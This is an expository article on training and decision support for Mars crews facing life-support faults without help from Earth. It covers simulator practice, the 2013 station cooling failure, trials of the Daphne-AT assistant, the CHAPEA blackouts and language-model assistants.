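Simulation need not take much of a crew's week. Suppose there are 20 critical fault procedures and two people practise each one for half an hour every three months. That comes to 80 person-hours a year, or about an hour and a half a week for the whole crew. The crew in the 1997 air test spent about that much time on maintenance every day.

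The simulator can also be simple. Bainbridge argued that a very primitive one can teach how a process behaves, and that only fast, accurate reactions require high fidelity. The simulator does have to run if trainees are to recognize faults that appear as changes over time, because a picture of the control panel won't show them. Buchner notes that high-fidelity simulators are costly and can be hard to adapt to new scenarios. Life-support engineers may already have a suitable simulator. Before the water hardware arrived, Johnson's engineers ran their procedures against simulated equipment on a laptop.

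Operating the real equipment by hand also keeps people familiar with its present condition. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. A crew member could run one brine purge by hand each week while the software monitored for mistakes. But crews would not break a working oxygen generator for practice, so they learn routine operation this way much better than fault handling. Each manual session also carries a small risk.

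Just-in-time instruction requires no advance training and suits long procedures that a crew will rarely need, but the astronaut still has to identify the fault before she can choose the right instructions. Bainbridge added that people following advice act more slowly than those who can work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in thinking about the process.

Rotating the duty gives more people experience with faults, but each person gets less of it. The water hardware stopped about once every 11 days, so four people taking equal turns would each handle a stoppage about every six weeks, which might keep their skills fresh. But at the International Space Station's average of 1.7 urgent incidents a year, each would lead the response to one about every two years and four months, which is far too seldom to count as practice.

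### Practising for faults nobody has foreseen

Repeating known procedures prepares a crew for known faults. In the pilot study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training handled the three failures no better than pilots who did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines practise a few familiar failures and that this does not help pilots with other failures. *Negative transfer of training of suboptimal degrees of variability* (Landman, Pennings and colleagues, 2022) likewise distinguishes routine skills from the adaptive skills people need in unexpected situations.

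No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers know nothing about. Bainbridge therefore proposed teaching general strategies, using rare faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Trainers on Earth could send a new fault to the onboard simulator every month without telling the crew what it was. Signal delay would not matter, because the exercise would run entirely on board. Some faults could be based on recorded failures, and the data logs that the control team kept for the whole water test are one possible source.

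Comparing independent instruments is one strategy that works even when people don't know the fault in advance. When the altimeter lagged, all five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. So did seven of the eleven who did check, which suggests that people also need practice acting on what they find. In the water system, an astronaut could compare a pump's speed reading with the flow downstream before deciding the pump had failed. If the water was still flowing normally, she would check the sensor before taking the pump apart.

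## Diagnosing unexpected faults when Earth cannot help in time

Comparing two instruments can show an astronaut which reading to doubt, but finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault may take more knowledge of the machinery than a crew of four has. On the International Space Station, mission control supplies that knowledge within minutes. A crew near Mars would need some of it on board, mainly for faults too urgent to wait for help from Earth and too unusual for a standard emergency drill.

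### What the crew would have to replace

Vera counts about 70 flight controllers in Houston across three daily shifts, covering 22 specialities. Together they have about 500 years of console experience, and engineers who investigate faults from a separate room bring the total to about 660 years. McTigue, Panontin and colleagues report in *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit* that controllers train for an average of two years before they qualify. If a crew of four divided the specialities equally, each astronaut would cover five or six.

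The station's crew also lack the controllers' records. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, note that the station carries no engineering data. They cite a study that split decision-making on the station into 14 functions. Mission Control performed 11 alone, and the crew performed the other three in contact with controllers.

Written procedures solve only part of the problem because, as Vera puts it, they are "one failure deep". A procedure for a stopped pump may assume that the backup pump and the sensors still work. When a second failure breaks that assumption, controllers have to reason through the problem themselves. They ask how soon the fault will do harm, what could go wrong next, whether one cause explains several alarms, and which other readings would confirm their suspicion.

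Even trained engineers find this hard at first. McTigue and colleagues describe a simulation in which trainee controllers started with the laboratory module's two internal cooling loops joined into one. A computer that passed on sensor data then failed, and the readings from one loop disappeared. The trainees decided that restarting the computer could wait. Their instructors next simulated a leak of toxic ammonia. Because the loops were joined and one had no readings, the trainees could not tell where the leak was and had to vent both. This would have damaged the station irreversibly, and the crew would probably still have died.

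The computer failure mattered only because it hid the next failure. McTigue and colleagues think better decision support might have led the trainees to restart the computer first and separate the loops in case of a leak.

### The 2013 cooling failure, moved to a Mars flight

Two external loops of ammonia carry heat from the station's equipment to radiators. On 11 December 2013, the pump in one loop shut down automatically because the ammonia had become too cold. With the pump off, about half of the station's equipment was at risk of overheating.

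In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reconstructed the response and then worked out how it might go on a spacecraft bound for Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay each way. Advice from Earth could not arrive until at least 40 minutes after the alarm.

| Step | On the station in 2013 | On the way to Mars | Could the crew wait for Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what has failed | Controllers assess the alarms at once | The crew sort through more than 30 alarms in half an hour | No |
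| Restart the pump | Controllers begin within minutes | The crew begin almost immediately | No |
| Protect the equipment | Controllers decide what to turn off and what to cool another way | The crew decide, while restarting the pump | No |
| Find out why the loop is too cold | Controllers start testing a valve after half an hour, and engineers study its history | The crew test the valve themselves | Not for the first tests |
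| Replace the pump module | Astronauts make a spacewalk after days of attempted workarounds | The crew make a spacewalk without live guidance | Yes for planning, no during the work |

The diagnosis was difficult because the valve had jammed and was not in the position controllers had commanded. The valve controls how much of the ammonia goes through the cold radiators and how much bypasses them. Controllers had commanded a full bypass, but the loop stayed colder than it should have been. A crew who assumed the valve had moved as commanded would think the loop was safe, and could then circulate ammonia cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger and cause a leak.

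Earth could not run the valve tests for the crew. Controllers would be working from data 20 minutes old and would wait another 40 minutes to see what each command had done, so Parisi and colleagues assume they would not send any commands. Meanwhile, leaving the pump off would let equipment overheat, but running it might freeze the loop. A failure in the second loop would end all cooling.

In the reimagined version, the crew identify the jammed valve and finish restarting the pump within two hours. Parisi and colleagues call this timeline optimistic. No crew took part, and the researchers already knew the answer, so the exercise shows which jobs would fall to the crew but not how often they would succeed. Two of the four astronauts could easily be busy with the pump and the valve while the other two decided what to turn off, leaving nobody to watch for the next failure.

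The engineers in Houston also consulted the valve's manufacturing data and records of its past behaviour, which existed only on the ground. Storing such records on board would be easier than finding the relevant page during an emergency.

### How Daphne-AT works

Engineers at Texas A&M University developed Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant for life-support faults, with NASA funding. Selva, Josan and colleagues describe it in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*. It receives live readings from a simulated life-support system and has a *knowledge graph*, a set of several hundred linked facts about the equipment, its known anomalies and the procedures for resolving them.

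Suppose that carbon dioxide in the cabin starts to rise:

1. Daphne-AT compares the reading with its normal range and alerts the crew when it goes outside.
2. It suggests causes that fit the pattern of abnormal readings, such as a failure of the machine that removes carbon dioxide.
3. It finds the procedure linked to that failure and shows it to the crew, who carry out the repair.

The first step is ordinary limit checking. The other two steps save the astronaut from having to remember which faults produce this pattern or search for the right procedure.

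*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of the assistant with 12 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering and an average age of 25. Each person tried to resolve five life-support anomalies with Daphne-AT and five without it, under time pressure. They worked in a three-dimensional computer model of HERA, a habitat at Johnson Space Center where NASA isolates volunteer crews.

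| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness, as participants rated it | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

The gain in anomalies resolved is large for so small a group. The situation awareness result is much weaker, and it comes from SART self-ratings, which can rise just because the work feels easier.

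### Why the gain shrank in NASA's habitat

The team then tested Daphne-AT in the real HERA. In the first mission, each of the four crew members handled six anomalies individually, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then handled six harder ones together, again half with the assistant. Selva and colleagues reported soon afterwards that all their results so far, from the laboratory and the habitat, showed significant improvements.

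That did not last, because Texas A&M Engineering later reported that Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long the HERA participants took to resolve anomalies. The university says the trial had eight crews of four. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) gives four 45-day missions with 16 people in total, which is more likely to be right because Josan worked on the study.

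Selva attributes part of the difference to training and experience. The laboratory participants were graduate students, while the HERA crews included engineers and pilots who had more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve anomalies. Someone who already knows the right procedure gains little from software that finds it. TWiT's *More AI in Space* (2025), an interview with Selva, also mentions emergency charts, which are a strong alternative to the assistant if the crew know them well.

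The physical setting probably mattered too. In the laboratory, people repaired a virtual habitat at a computer, whereas the HERA crews handled physical hardware, and an assistant cannot speed up steps such as opening a panel. The team also abandoned the voice interface for the whole HERA campaign. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) report in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that speech recognition worked much worse in the habitat than in the laboratory, probably because of echo. People also needed to talk to the assistant with their hands full, which the interface did not allow.

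Finally, a non-significant result from 16 people doesn't rule out a useful time saving. Saving time also wasn't the clearest benefit in the laboratory study, and a crew could take just as long with Daphne-AT but make fewer mistakes.

Selva's explanation would be easy to test by giving students and professionals the same anomalies in the same habitat. If he is right, the assistant's benefit to a Mars crew would depend on how much they had forgotten. They would leave Earth as experts, but after a year without practice they might benefit as much as the students did. Neither trial tested people after such a gap.

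Josan reports an average trust score of 30.7 in the laboratory, compared with 26.0 for individual sessions and 30.6 for group sessions in the HERA habitat. The 4.7-point drop in individual sessions is hardly larger than its standard error, about 4.1, so it could easily be chance.

### When the real cause is not on the list

Both trials used faults with known procedures, so they are a fair test of how quickly people find and follow the right instructions, but a poor test of how people handle a problem like the cooling failure, in which controllers had to work out what was wrong with the valve.

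The first version of Daphne-AT could not use anything the crew told it. Dutta and colleagues planned a version that would ask the crew for help when the readings had two possible causes, such as a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. The crew would look at the filter, and the assistant would combine what they saw with the sensor data.

The arithmetic shows both the value of this and its main danger. Suppose that the two causes are equally likely at first, and that the astronaut reports a clean filter. If a clean filter looks clean 95 per cent of the time, and a clogged one looks clean 10 per cent of the time, then

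P(faulty sensor) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.90

One observation has raised the probability of a faulty sensor from 50 to 90 per cent. But the calculation would give the same result if the real cause were a stuck valve missing from the knowledge graph, and the crew would lose time replacing a good sensor.

Adding "some other cause" to the list reduces this risk. Assume that it starts at 20 per cent, that the two known causes start at 40 per cent each, and that an unknown cause would leave the filter clean. Finding a clean filter then raises the probability of a sensor fault to about 62 per cent and that of an unknown cause to about 31 per cent, which gives the crew a reason to test the sensor before they replace it. The 20 per cent is a guess, but leaving the option out means guessing zero.

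An explanation could also help the crew catch a wrong diagnosis. In *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) had people resolve simulated anomalies in two sessions and measured their performance, workload, awareness and trust. The assistant gave a diagnosis and a recommendation in both sessions, but explained the diagnosis in only one. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) examines which kind of explanation works best.

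More trust in the assistant helps only when the assistant is right. An explanation such as "the filter is clogged because flow has fallen" may sound convincing but add nothing. If the explanation names the readings behind the diagnosis, an astronaut can notice that one of them comes from a sensor she already distrusts. An experiment has to include some wrong diagnoses to show which kind of explanation protects a crew.

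### What crews have managed without Mission Control

NASA has let station crews take over some monitoring from ground controllers. Wu and Vera describe software that put crews in charge of their laptops, which controllers usually maintain, and an analyser that measures organic carbon in the drinking water. The analyses ran once or twice a week, took about three hours each, and normally needed several exchanges with the ground. With the new software, the crew saw the analysed results first and contacted Mission Control only if they thought something was wrong.

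The crew said the software was easy to use and improved their awareness. Mavrakis, Law and Shum note in *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* that astronauts in a separate study of 50-second delays on the station said it made them more autonomous. These are opinions about two forgiving systems: poor water quality usually leaves days or weeks to respond, NASA does not count the laptops as critical, and the crew could always call Houston.

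A related NASA program suggests likely causes and recovery procedures for electrical faults. Flight controllers who tried it in a test habitat reported having less work, and crew members reported better awareness. Wu and Vera add that both programs can help only with problems that somebody anticipated and coded.

In NASA's second CHAPEA mission, four volunteers spent 378 days in a simulated Mars habitat at Johnson Space Center. Around the midpoint, NASA cut off all communication with mission control for two weeks, as would happen when the Sun is between Earth and Mars. NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), a podcast episode, includes recordings the crew made during and after the blackout.

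During the blackout, the crew stopped their simulated spacewalks because nobody could help if one went wrong. They spent much of the time on maintenance, science and training. One pump failed, in the equipment that watered a pepper plant. Two crew members noticed, took out the tray and fitted a spare while keeping the roots clean. They did the repair competently, but the fault was easy to fix because its cause was obvious and they had a spare part. We can therefore learn more from the blackout about planning than about diagnosing faults.

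That planning includes the end of a blackout. When the signal returned, both ends had two weeks of stored data to send, and sending everything at once could have kept the link blocked. The commander had drawn up a schedule that sent the most important data first. A Mars crew with a partly diagnosed fault would want readings related to that fault sent before science images and personal videos.

The mission ended on 31 October 2026, and the crew began two weeks of evaluations and debriefs. In NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (2026), medical officer Ellen Ellis says the main thing she learned was that a Mars crew "requires a highly integrated ground team". The first CHAPEA crew had a similar blackout, so researchers can compare the two. NASA (2026) hopes some of the data will help it design decision aids for crews with delayed communication.

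### Language models and NASA's 2026 request

In early 2026, NASA asked American organizations what they could offer for diagnosing faults without help from Earth. Responses were due by 18 February, and the request was for planning only, with no contract on offer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*.

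NASA requested tools that could estimate how certain a diagnosis was, predict how long a fault would take to have an effect, and write and check new procedures for unforeseen faults, rather than only find stored ones. The tools would have to run on limited computers and explain their output to a crew under pressure. NASA's test cases include urine processors and carbon dioxide scrubbers, with data from simulations, ground equipment and the station.

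Checking a new procedure may be the hardest part of handling an unexpected fault. Software could first run the steps on a model of the equipment, but if the model contains the same mistake as the diagnosis, a bad procedure will pass. Ground controllers should also check the procedure when there is time.

Large language models are an obvious candidate for talking with the crew. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes AMAIA, the French space agency's assistant, which runs without an internet connection. A small program handles simple requests, such as reading the carbon dioxide level, typically in under a fifth of a second. It passes anything complicated to a language model, which chooses a tool, processes the result and selects the next step.

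In one example, a user asks what maintenance was done on a water recycler last week and whether its efficiency is normal. The model would search the maintenance log, read the current data and compare it with the normal range in the manual. The software searches the documents by converting the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieving the passages whose numbers are most similar. Using these passages makes invented answers less likely, but if a fault was unforeseen, the closest passage may describe a different problem.

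A crew tried an early version of AMAIA at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah. It can answer questions and operate equipment such as lights. For life support, the consent setting in NASA's procedure software would be a sensible way to keep a misunderstood sentence from stopping a pump.

UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a spacewalk benchmark of more than 600 tasks based on NASA operations. Language models did well at retrieving procedures but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies, which the cooling failure required. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap. The university's own system supplements its language model with simulations of the vehicle and the astronaut's body to check whether a plan is feasible. Mavrakis and colleagues propose models that can also interpret images, so an astronaut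 could show the assistant a damaged part instead of describing it.

### Would the help make crews more dependent?

An assistant that supplies every diagnosis could leave the crew less able to make one. After the doctors in the colonoscopy study got used to having AI, they found fewer growths without it, and an astronaut who reads a cause off a screen gets little practice at finding it. Wu and Vera also report a warning from software developers that people tend to trust imperfect aids too much. Depending on the assistant would do the most harm when a fault was new, because the assistant is most likely to be wrong then.

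Space crews have always depended on Mission Control, and no amount of practice would give four people the knowledge of 70 controllers. An onboard assistant replaces some of that dependence with dependence on software. But software may keep matching a strange problem to known faults, whereas a controller can recognize that it is strange and call a colleague.

McTigue and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that software can lead people through the reasoning. They sketched a display for the computer failure in the trainees' simulation. It would show which functions the crew had lost and what depended on them, then prompt the user to consider how this limited their options. Its prompts follow the questions controllers learn to ask: what is happening, why, what to do about it, and whether it worked. An astronaut who uses such a display for small faults would practice the method she needs for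 large ones.

The display is only a sketch, and McTigue and colleagues say it needs testing. Controllers also learn by making mistakes in simulations and hearing from experts what they did wrong, which a display cannot fully replace. The Daphne-AT trials compared people with and without help but were not designed to show how months of help affect a person's own ability. A trial to test that would need one group to use an assistant that gives answers and another to use one that asks questions. After several months, both groups would face a new fault with their assistants turned off.

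Until somebody runs that experiment, the time to effect is a reasonable guide. If water quality is declining over weeks, the assistant could ask the astronaut for her diagnosis before showing its suggestions, which adds only a few minutes. During a leak, it should immediately show everything it has. The crew also need access to critical procedures without the assistant, because the fault may be in the computer that runs it.
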